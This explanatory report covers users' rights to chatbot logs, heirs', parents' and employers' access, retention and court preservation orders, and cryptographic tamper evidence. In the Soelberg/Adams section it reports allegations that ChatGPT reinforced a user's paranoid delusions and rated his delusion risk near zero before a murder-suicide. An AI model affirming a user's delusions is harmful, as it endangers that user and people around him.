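The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to the specific pieces of personal information that a business has collected about them, in a portable format. The business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45. Small companies and nonprofits are mostly exempt.

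California has answered the question about inferences more directly than Europe. In a March 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can obtain the inferences a business has drawn to build a profile of them, even those it generated internally. To withhold an inference as a trade secret, the business must show that the inference itself is one. The opinion does not bind courts, but it suggests that a Californian could ask for the note about fear of failure, though the business could keep the method that produced it secret.

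Enforcement is weaker. Individuals can sue over certain data breaches, as the legal site Terms.Law notes, but not over an ignored access request. They have to take that complaint to the attorney general or the state's privacy agency.

About twenty states now have general privacy laws with some right of access. In Connecticut, that right has expressly covered inferences since July 2026. Laws written for chatbots have focused on other protections. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a survey of state and federal legislation, lists the main data protection themes as data security, limits on training and limits on sharing, and doesn't include users' access to their own logs.

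### The People-First Chatbot Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would give users a federal right to their transcripts. Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced the *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) on 9 July. A provider that keeps a user's chat log would have to supply it on request, in a downloadable format that both people and machines can read. The provider would also have to delete the log on request, and could not keep it for more than five years unless required by law. To obtain the log, a government body would need a warrant under the federal wiretap statute, which is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant.

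Unlike California's law, the bill would let individuals sue a provider that refuses access. They could recover their actual losses or up to $10,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and a court could award up to five times that amount for a knowing violation. However, the bill sets no deadline for providers to respond and doesn't require them to keep logs.

The bill defines "chat log" as the information a user gives the chatbot, the output the chatbot generates, and any record of either. This clearly covers the transcript, but it leaves out the system prompt, documents the agent retrieved, the results of its tools and the decisions of filters. The definition is less clear about reasoning traces and tool calls. The model generates both, so a user could argue that they are "output", while a company could answer that output means what the user receives. The bill would let the Federal Trade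 Commission write rules, which might settle this.

The bill counts inferences about users as personal data, which users can have deleted, but oddly its right of access covers only the chat log. A user could have a company delete its inferences without ever reading them. The sponsors' summary describes a broader right of access than the bill's text does. In *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026), Foushee's office describes a right to "access and delete retained chat logs and personal data".

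Many customer service agents could fall outside the bill, because it excludes software that gives only contextualised replies and cannot discuss topics beyond a narrow purpose. Air Canada's chatbot might have qualified for that exclusion, but a retailer's agent built on a general model might not if customers can get it to discuss unrelated topics.

The bill grew out of *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model text written for three advocacy groups. The model text defines "chat log" the same way but doesn't exclude narrow agents, so it would cover more customer service. It would let companies keep logs for ten years.

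The federal bill has not advanced beyond the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to *H.R. 9619 (119th) Legislative Design* from the bill tracker PolicySoup. If the bill is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### The argument over the hidden parts

A transcript shows what the agent told the customer, but often not why. If the retailer used its system prompt to tell the agent to discourage cash refunds, a customer who sees only the messages may assume a misleading answer was a mistake. Fuller access would also let outsiders check what companies say about their products. OpenAI's documentation indicates that ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of participants. That figure is rough, because they used a model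 to label the memories and its labels matched those of human labellers only 74% of the time. They could test the policy only because the export included the memory tool.

Security is the companies' most practical objection. Someone who can read the exact instructions and filter thresholds can look for ways around them, and a fuller export gives more to a thief who takes over the account. Companies could address much of this concern by telling users what a filter decided about their messages without revealing the threshold. Delaying exports can also help against thieves. Google already delays them by two days for people in its Advanced Protection Program, which is for users at high risk of attack.

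Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for a blanket refusal, since European law has a way to test such claims case by case. A trade secrecy claim is stronger for a long system prompt that took months to develop than for a sentence about one customer.

The companies also worry that rivals will train their own models on the outputs of the companies' models, a practice called distillation. Reasoning traces are especially useful for this because they show intermediate steps. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw traces. One person's log would be of little use to a rival, but people can pool their exports. Karnam and colleagues paid each donor at most $12 and collected 825,000 exchanges for no more than $3,600 in donor payments. If those files had contained full reasoning traces, a competitor could have collected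 them just as cheaply.

This is a good argument against putting full traces in every export, but a much weaker one for withholding the trace of a single conversation from someone in a dispute over a refund or a death. A company could give that trace to a court or an independent expert, who would need to read it but would have no reason to train a model on it.

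## Can parents, heirs and employers read someone else's conversations?

Export tools and access rights are for the person who had the conversation. Parents, other relatives and employers may also want to read it, sometimes against that person's wishes or after their death. Their access depends on their relationship to the user and on whether the account was personal or provided by an employer.

### The Adams case

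Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* dates the deaths to 3 August 2025. Soelberg had talked to ChatGPT for months, and his mother's estate says it told him that a printer in her home office was a surveillance device. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, a statement from the lawyers for his own estate, says ChatGPT put his "Delusion Risk Score" near zero when he asked for a clinical evaluation.

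First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December 2025. The bank drew on several hours of videos that Soelberg had posted on YouTube, in which he scrolls through his chats. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing his mother or himself. If such a conversation took place, it is probably in the chats from his last days. The bank alleges that OpenAI has those chats and refuses to hand over the full history.

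Accounts of OpenAI's reason differ. Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025), citing the complaint, reports that the company invoked "a separate confidentiality agreement". An essay on veda.ng describes this as a term Soelberg himself had accepted. The difference matters because his estate could arguably waive a promise made to protect his privacy.

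In its public statement, OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and did not address the merits of the claims. Two weeks earlier, the company had argued in the Raine case that a court should consider the user's full chat history.

Two rulings have followed, and neither decided who may read the chats. The first, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated the suits against OpenAI in February and included the bank's suit over the bank's objection. It also barred motions about the disclosure of evidence during the pause, so the bank could not ask the court to compel OpenAI to disclose any. Both sides still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith.

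The second ruling came in a separate federal suit by Soelberg's estate, which Emily Lyons administers. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of the bank's case, but he refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasoning that what caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with what caused her son's suicide. Soelberg's estate can therefore seek the chats as evidence in its own case.

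### What the law gives an heir

Soelberg's estate may also be able to get the chats outside the lawsuit. Almost every US state, including Connecticut, has adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act (RUFADAA), a 2015 model law that governs when executors and other representatives can obtain a dead person's online accounts and files.

If the company offers an online tool for naming someone to receive a user's data after death, a choice made there overrides even a will. Without such a choice, the user's will or a similar document applies, and if that doesn't cover the data, the company's terms of service do. Google and Apple have such tools, but OpenAI does not, according to veda.ng. A ChatGPT user who wants a relative to have the chats therefore needs to say so in a will or similar document, and few people are likely to have done that.

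If the user left no instructions, an executor's access depends largely on how a court classifies a chatbot conversation. Under RUFADAA, an executor can get the content of electronic communications, such as emails, only if the user consented or a court directs the company to disclose it. The executor normally gets other digital assets, such as stored files, unless the user objected.

The veda.ng essay treats ChatGPT logs as communications, but that is debatable. The legal definition of communications comes from federal laws that Congress wrote in 1986 with messages between people in mind. A chatbot user exchanges messages with a company's software, and the saved transcript resembles a private document at least as much as a letter. If a court treated the logs as private documents, OpenAI would have a much weaker basis for refusing Soelberg's estate access to them.

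The main court decision on a dead user's messages is *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017). John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in 2006 without a will, and his siblings, as representatives of his estate, asked Yahoo for his email. Yahoo replied that the Stored Communications Act, one of the 1986 laws, prohibited disclosure. The highest court in Massachusetts disagreed. The act lets a company disclose messages with the user's lawful consent, and the court held that a personal representative can give that consent after the user's death. But the act doesn't require disclosure in that situation, so the court sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Yahoo's terms of service allowed it to refuse anyway.

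Soelberg's estate could rely on the reasoning in *Ajemian*, although the ruling does not bind courts in California or Connecticut. It could also cite OpenAI's terms of use, under which users own both what they type and what ChatGPT produces. The veda.ng essay reports the argument that the chats became the estate's property when Soelberg died. The essay attributes the argument to Adams's estate, but it appears to have confused the two lawsuits, and the argument makes sense only for Soelberg's estate.

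Adams never used ChatGPT. Her executor can't consent on Soelberg's behalf or inherit his account, and RUFADAA gives the executor no right to someone else's data. The executor has to persuade a court to order disclosure, or persuade Soelberg's estate to share what it obtains. The estates might cooperate against OpenAI, but their interests could also conflict, since Soelberg killed Adams and her heirs might have a claim against his estate. A victim's estate can therefore have a weaker legal claim than the user's estate to know what an AI said about the victim, even when its moral claim is stronger.

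European data protection law offers heirs little, because the GDPR does not cover the dead and leaves the matter to each country, but inheritance law can help them more. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a mother could access the Facebook account of her 15-year-old daughter, who had been killed by an underground train in Berlin. The parents wanted to know whether her death was suicide. The court held that the contract with Facebook passed to the heirs like any other contract. Facebook objected that the girl's friends expected their messages to stay private, which the court took seriously but rejected. This objection is much weaker for a chatbot because no other person takes part in the conversation, though the user may well have written about other people.

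Facebook then gave the mother a USB stick with a PDF of about 14,000 pages. In 2020 the same court held that this was not enough and that she was entitled to use the account as her daughter had, except that she could not post from it.

### What parents can see

Parents often have a clearer right to a child's conversations as heirs, after the child dies, than while the child is alive. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 did not let parents read the chats. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory and voice. If OpenAI's systems and its human reviewers find signs of a serious safety risk, such as self-harm, the company alerts the parent but does not send the transcript. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

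Other companies chose to give parents summaries. In March 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, began offering parents a weekly email showing how much time their child spent on the service and which characters they talked to most. It stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI, but not the full chats. A parent with the passcode to a teenager's phone can often read more than any of these tools show, unless the teenager deletes the chats.

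Recent chatbot laws have mostly regulated the product, not parents' access to conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York has required companion chatbots to detect suicidal statements and point users to crisis services since November 2025. Neither law gives parents a transcript or an alert. Florida is trying to use the courts instead. Its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI in June, opens by disputing the company's web page on parental controls.

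An older federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, goes further for young children. Until a child turns 13, a parent can review the personal information that a service covered by the act has collected from the child, which should include much of what the child typed into a chatbot. In the UK, the right of access belongs to the child at any age, and a parent can normally use it only if the child agrees or is too young to understand the right. Under the UK regulator's code on children's data, a service that lets parents monitor a child should also show the child an obvious sign while this is happening.

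Adam Raine's death illustrates the case for telling parents more, since his parents learned of the chats only afterwards. Parents are responsible for a child's safety, have information about the child that a chatbot lacks, and can take steps that it cannot, such as removing a weapon from the house.

Teenagers also have good reasons to want some privacy. They may ask a chatbot about their sexuality, a pregnancy or violence at home, and in some families they would be in danger if a parent read the conversation. Monitoring can also stop them from asking. In a randomised trial from 1997, Ford, Millstein and colleagues had 562 Californian teenagers listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised confidentiality, the share willing to disclose sensitive information rose from 39% to 47%, and the share willing to come back rose from 53% to 67%. Teenagers may not respond to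 chatbots as they do to doctors, and those who avoid a monitored chatbot may use another one instead. For a parent, that would be worse than an alert system, because the other chatbot may have no safeguards.

Doctors and therapists usually keep a teenager's confidence unless there is a serious risk of harm, and alerts to parents follow the same principle. Alerts seem a better default for teenagers than giving parents full transcripts. If OpenAI's filters flagged Adam Raine's messages, as his parents allege, a working alert could have warned them without showing them his chats. But alerts depend on linked accounts and on filters that catch the right conversations, and a parent who receives none can't tell whether the child is safe or the system has failed.

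### What employers can see

With a workplace account, the employer is the AI company's customer and can usually read what its staff write. OpenAI's Compliance API lets companies with ChatGPT Enterprise copy employees' conversations and uploaded files into the software they use for legal searches and security checks. Anthropic added a similar interface for Claude Enterprise in 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot stores prompts and answers in a hidden folder of the employee's mailbox, where authorised staff can search them. If the employer has set a retention policy, a copy can remain there after the employee deletes the chat. Employees with a ChatGPT Enterprise account don't have the export option, so they may have less access to their own conversations than their employer does.

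Employers have ordinary reasons to use these tools. A bank may have to keep business communications for its regulator, and a company may need to find out whether someone pasted customer data into a chat. But people also ask work chatbots about their health, their rights or how to complain about a manager, and an employer could find those questions with a keyword search.

US law sets few limits on an employer that searches its own systems. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and federal labour law restricts spying on union activity. But no general federal rule protects a private question that an employee asks a company chatbot.

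European employers need a better reason to read employees' conversations. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an engineer lost his job after his employer recorded his messages on a work account, including intimate ones to his fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It said they should have asked whether he knew in advance that his employer might read the content, whether the employer had a legitimate reason, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. It added that an employer's rules "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Under the GDPR, an employer usually can't rely on employees' consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse. A targeted search after a suspected data leak could meet these tests, but routine reading of everyone's chats probably could not.

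In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, also have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court ruled against a works council that wanted to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own private accounts. The court ruled this way partly because the employer could not see what employees typed into those accounts. That reason would not apply to a company-run account that gave administrators access to the conversations.

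### Public officials

An official's conversations can also reach the public. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained from his department under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. The department said that he used the technology but that it did not replace advice from officials.

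The records were harmless, but they showed that a minister's questions to a chatbot can count as official information. In 2025, reporters for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used the same approach on a larger scale, obtaining thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from officials in two cities in Washington state.

Freedom of information law covers official business, so a minister's questions about a family illness should stay private even if they are in the same account as official chats. Someone therefore has to separate the two. The UK's information regulator says official information in a private account can fall under the Freedom of Information Act, but when a minister uses a personal ChatGPT account, the department may have to rely on the minister to search it and hand over the relevant chats. With a government-run account, the department could do the search itself, but it would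 also have access to everything else the minister typed there.

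## How long should conversations be kept, and who can overrule a deletion?

Heirs, employers and customers can read a conversation only if someone has kept it. The company that holds the record usually decides how long to keep it, and users can often shorten that period by deleting the chat, but a court can override both. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted, and OpenAI agreed to keep storing many of them after the order ended.

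### What the companies keep

The table shows the retention periods in force in early December 2026. They come mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers) and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (for businesses).

| Kind of record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it or an employer's policy removes it | Until the user deletes it; also a de-identified copy for up to 5 years if the user allows training |
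| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary or incognito chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts |
| Chat flagged for breaking the rules | As long as security or the law requires | Up to 2 years for the text, 7 years for the safety scores |
| Feedback from the user | Not listed | 5 years |
| Business requests through the API | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Requests under zero data retention | Not stored, with exceptions | Not stored, with exceptions |

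In 2025, Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users could choose 3 or 36 months instead. Separate limits apply to temporary chats (72 hours) and reviewed chats (three years).

A long retention period doesn't always preserve useful evidence. The five-year period Anthropic announced in 2025 for training data applies to de-identified copies, so the company may be unable to find one person's conversation among them. OpenAI also doesn't delete chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. In both cases the company keeps the user's words, but the user may be unable to retrieve them.

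Anthropic can keep a flagged chat's safety score for five years after deleting the chat. A user who wanted to challenge the score would then have no transcript to cite as evidence.

The 30-day limit on API requests matters most to people who deal with a deployer. A ChatGPT user can scroll back to a chat from last year, but the customer with the coffee machine depends on the retailer's log because the provider normally deletes its copy within a month.

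### Zero data retention in practice

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store a business customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI offers this only to customers it approves. Even under such an agreement, some API features have to save files or conversation threads to work. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so staff can review and report them.

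Providers also want records so that they can detect misuse. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offered them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Business customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By then, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping the text. If it works, companies will have one less reason to store conversations, but someone will still need to read what the agent wrote when there is a dispute.

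The agreement binds only the provider, so the retailer can still keep its own log for years. But the customer loses the provider's copy, which might have revealed any changes to the retailer's log. If the retailer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or one of Google's cloud services, the cloud company processes the requests and applies its own retention terms, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

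### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs want to show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users. Much of the evidence is in users' conversations, and OpenAI continued to delete some of them under its ordinary policies.

At a hearing in January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang described a hypothetical user who gets around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. Wang did not order OpenAI to preserve all chats at that point. On 13 May, after the news organisations raised the matter again, Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting ChatGPT's output logs and to store separately any it would normally have erased. The order applied even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

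According to Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention, whose data OpenAI did not store. Individual subscribers therefore lost the right to have their chats deleted, while large organisations kept it. OpenAI told users that the order did not change whether it trained models on their chats.

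On 16 May, Wang (2025), in *Order*, refused OpenAI's request to reconsider but left open whether preserving everything was proportionate. A week later, OpenAI (2025) argued in a longer brief that users own their conversations and should decide which ones to delete. It compared the preservation order to forbidding all Gmail users to delete email in case someone had copied a newspaper article. OpenAI also wrote that, by the news organisations' own estimate, at most 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

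That is about one conversation in 17,000. At that rate, ten billion conversations would include about 600,000. OpenAI said it had tens of billions, so the news organisations would have plenty of evidence without the deleted ones. The deleted conversations mattered mainly if they differed from the rest, for example because people who got around paywalls were more likely to delete theirs.

OpenAI proposed testing this with two random samples, one containing only chats it normally keeps and the other also including chats it would normally delete. The news organisations rejected the proposal. Mixing the chats would have made any difference between deleted and retained ones hard to detect. If 10% of the mixed sample were deleted chats, and relevant outputs appeared in 0.012% of deleted chats and 0.006% of retained ones, the overall rate in the mixed sample would rise only to 0.0066%. Each sample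 would need about 14 million chats for the gap to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Comparing deleted chats directly with retained ones would have taken only about 200,000 of each.

OpenAI also offered to preserve the future chats of particular users if the news organisations could show that those users had generated relevant outputs. Almost all users could then still have deleted their chats, but the news organisations could hardly identify the relevant users without seeing the logs.

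District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. He said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Users were not parties to the case, and Wang turned down a ChatGPT user, Aidan Hunt, who asked to join it to defend users' privacy.

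The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty by agreement and let OpenAI resume ordinary deletion from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to store what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites. The agreement sets no date for deleting the stored chats, so OpenAI may still have a conversation that a Californian deleted in July 2025.

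### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for its handling of the logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI has destroyed billions of consumer conversations and nearly all its API logs since the Times sued, and that it kept deleting after the order of May 2025. They also allege that it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million sampled conversations because they no longer existed.

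Some of the disputed logs still exist. OpenAI keeps conversations in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The news organisations say it compressed tens of billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable. In 2025, an OpenAI engineer told the court that the company would need to build a special system to search its logs for the news organisations' articles. The news organisations say the engineer's testimony in April 2026 showed that OpenAI could do such searches all along, but most of that testimony is redacted in the public filing. Users therefore can't tell much from a retention period about whether the company could find a conversation when asked.

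The news organisations want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want it to find, and tell the jury, that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying of their work, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. In its August reply, OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" and seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

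The allegation about deletions after the order looks the most dangerous for OpenAI. The heaviest penalties under Rule 37(e) depend on intent, which is hard to show when a company was carrying out its users' deletion requests under a policy older than the lawsuit. Rule 37(b), which covers disobeying a court order, doesn't require the same proof of intent.

There is no sign yet of a ruling on the July motion. In March, Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The chronology in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* runs to 30 October 2026 and lists no decision on the July motion, though OpenAI would have more reason to list a win than a loss. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the case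 was still awaiting summary judgment, a decision without a full trial, on 2 November.

### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period for logs from high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

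The act defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds a loan agent on OpenAI's model could therefore be both the agent's provider and its deployer.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

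Annex III includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, grade students or decide who gets public benefits. Most chatbot conversations fall outside it, including those about refunds, travel, homework and personal problems. The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so one user being in danger does not make a general chatbot high-risk. A family in the Raines' position probably couldn't rely on these rules.

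Even a high-risk system may not have to keep a transcript. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a record of relevant events, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. A hiring agent's log might show when the agent rejected an applicant and which software version was running, without including every message.

### Erasure and its exceptions

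The GDPR's storage limitation principle, by contrast, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. The regulation gives no number of days, so a retailer has to justify its own period. The possibility of a lawsuit is a reasonable reason to keep a chat about a refund, but a poor one to keep every idle question for ten years.

Article 17 lets people have their data erased in several situations, such as when the organisation no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent the organisation relied on. The organisation can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. The six-month rule in the AI Act could become such a requirement, but an order from a New York court is not one. OpenAI could have argued that it needed European users' deleted chats to defend itself, but it would have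 struggled to justify keeping all of them. This may help explain why the 2025 agreement released them.

Under Article 18, a user who needs data for a legal claim can also require a company to keep it and to stop using it for most other purposes, even when the company no longer needs it. The user has to ask before the data is deleted.

### A refund claimed after 80 days

Suppose the retailer's chatbot promises a customer a refund on 1 March, and the customer claims it 80 days later, on 20 May. The retailer refuses and asks for evidence. The table compares three retention periods, all starting on the day of the chat. The last column shows what would happen if the customer waited until 1 October to claim.

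| Retention period | Deletion date if nobody complains | Complaint on 20 May | Complaint on 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 31 March | Record gone for 50 days | Record gone |
| Six months | 1 September | Record available | Record gone for 30 days |
| Two years | 1 March, two years later | Record available | Record available |

Thirty days is too short here, and can even be shorter than the deadline an agent gives a customer. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he had 90 days to claim, so a company that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted the conversation while he still had two months left. A company should keep a conversation for at least as long as the longest deadline its agent gives customers, plus some time for them to complain.

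Keeping the record for six months would be enough for this customer, but the AI Act would not normally require it, because an ordinary refund chatbot is not high-risk. The retailer would have to choose the period itself. It would also have to suspend deletion after the complaint on 20 May, or the record could be deleted in September while the dispute was still unresolved.

Keeping transcripts for two years matches the basic limitation period, the time someone has to start a lawsuit, in British Columbia, where Moffatt claimed. But that period usually starts when the person discovers the claim, which for this customer might be on 20 May, when the request was refused. A transcript kept for two years from 1 March would then be deleted 80 days before the limitation period ended, unless the complaint had stopped the countdown to deletion.

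Storing conversations for longer also means keeping many more that nobody will dispute. A retailer with 1,000 chats a day would hold about 30,000 at a time under the 30-day rule, more than 180,000 under the six-month rule and 730,000 under the two-year rule.

### A short default with extensions

A retailer could delete most chats after a fixed period and keep only those that someone reports. For shopping and travel, six months seems a better default than 30 days or two years. It covers the 80-day claim and most return windows, and a retailer can check its own records to see how many complaints arrive later. The People-First Chatbot Act's five-year limit is a maximum, so it would not settle how long to keep chats.

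The extension has to apply to every copy. If the customer complains on day 20, the retailer should immediately ask the provider to keep its log too, because the provider may delete it ten days later. Complaining should also be easy. A button in the chat window that says "keep this conversation" would help more people than a right they have to invoke by letter.

Retailers could also base the retention period on what the conversation led to. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes linking an agent's session logs to a business outcome, such as a support case with a ticket number. A retailer that did this could keep a chat that led to a refund promise for as long as it keeps the order record, and delete questions about opening hours after a few weeks.

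This works less well for harm that people notice late. Someone may learn only after a diagnosis that a health chatbot gave them bad advice a year earlier, and a rejected job applicant may suspect discrimination only after hearing from others. Agents that give such advice need a longer default. Consumer chatbots already keep saved chats until the user deletes them, so the Raines could read months of their son's conversations. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024 and died the following April, so a six-month limit would have deleted his earliest chats before his death.

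Reports are least likely to save a record when the user wants it gone. A man who asks a chatbot how to track his former partner has a strong reason to delete the chat, and she may not know it exists. Keeping everyone's deleted chats would preserve that evidence, but it would also stop a frightened teenager from erasing a question about abuse at home. Holding deleted chats for 30 days, as OpenAI and Anthropic generally do, gives police or a court some time to act on a known threat. After that, an order naming particular accounts would harm other users far less than an order like the one in New York, as long as whoever needs the record can say whose it is.

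## How can a stored conversation be shown to be unaltered?

A conversation that a company has kept long enough may still be poor evidence if the company could have changed it. Suppose the customer with the coffee machine remembers a promise of a $180 refund, but the retailer produces a transcript that shows a promise of $180 in store credit. A few cryptographic methods, most of them decades old, can show whether the retailer changed the text after a certain date, but only if someone outside the retailer kept a small piece of data from that date.

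### One changed word

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. People can recover an unknown text from its hash only by guessing texts and hashing each one.

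Suppose the chat has three messages. The customer asks about returning the machine, the agent replies that a refund of $180 is on its way, and the customer says thanks. If the retailer hashed each message separately, someone could remove or reorder messages without affecting the other hashes. A hash chain avoids this by including the previous hash in each new one:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = H(*m<sub>i</sub>*, *h<sub>i−1</sub>*)

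Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the message, H is the hash function, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The table shows what happens if an employee later changes "refund" to "credit" in the second message and someone recomputes the hashes. The four-character hashes are invented to keep the example short.

| Hash | What goes into it | Stored during the chat | Recomputed after the change | Match |
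|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*<sub>1</sub> | The customer's question and the starting value | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| *h*<sub>2</sub> | The agent's reply and *h*<sub>1</sub> | b940 | 25da | No |
| *h*<sub>3</sub> | The customer's thanks and *h*<sub>2</sub> | e3f8 | 901b | No |

The third message is the same as before, but its hash changes because it is computed partly from the second hash. The last hash therefore depends on the whole conversation, and someone who kept only *h*<sub>3</sub> could detect a change to any of the three messages.

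The chain alone does not stop the retailer, which can replace the old hashes in its database with the new ones. The altered chat will then pass every internal check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, acknowledges that someone with full control of its database could rewrite the entire log, and that only a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal the change. If the retailer had emailed e3f8 to the customer when the chat ended, it could not produce a chat that says "credit" and matches that hash.

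### Signatures and timestamps

The customer may still need to prove that the hash came from the retailer, and a digital signature can do this. The retailer uses a secret key to compute a signature for the hash, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the secret key can make one. If the customer has a signed hash and the matching text, the retailer can't plausibly deny that it vouched for that version.

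A signature does not prove when the retailer made it, because the retailer could sign an altered chat next year and backdate it to last year. An outside service can provide a trusted timestamp. The retailer sends the service only a hash, not the conversation, and the service adds the time and signs the hash and time together. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) names RFC 3161, an internet standard, as the specification for such timestamps.

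A retailer that timestamps each chat on the day it happens can later show that the chat's text existed before anyone complained. To cheat, it would have to timestamp a false version that day too, which it would have reason to do only if it already expected a dispute. Without such outside evidence, relying on a company's log still means trusting the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes that such a log "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model".

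### Proving one conversation among a million

A Merkle tree lets a company avoid timestamping every conversation separately, and lets a court check one chat without reading everyone else's. With four chats, A, B, C and D, the company hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and C's and D's together. Finally, it hashes those two results into a single value, called the root. It needs to timestamp only the root.

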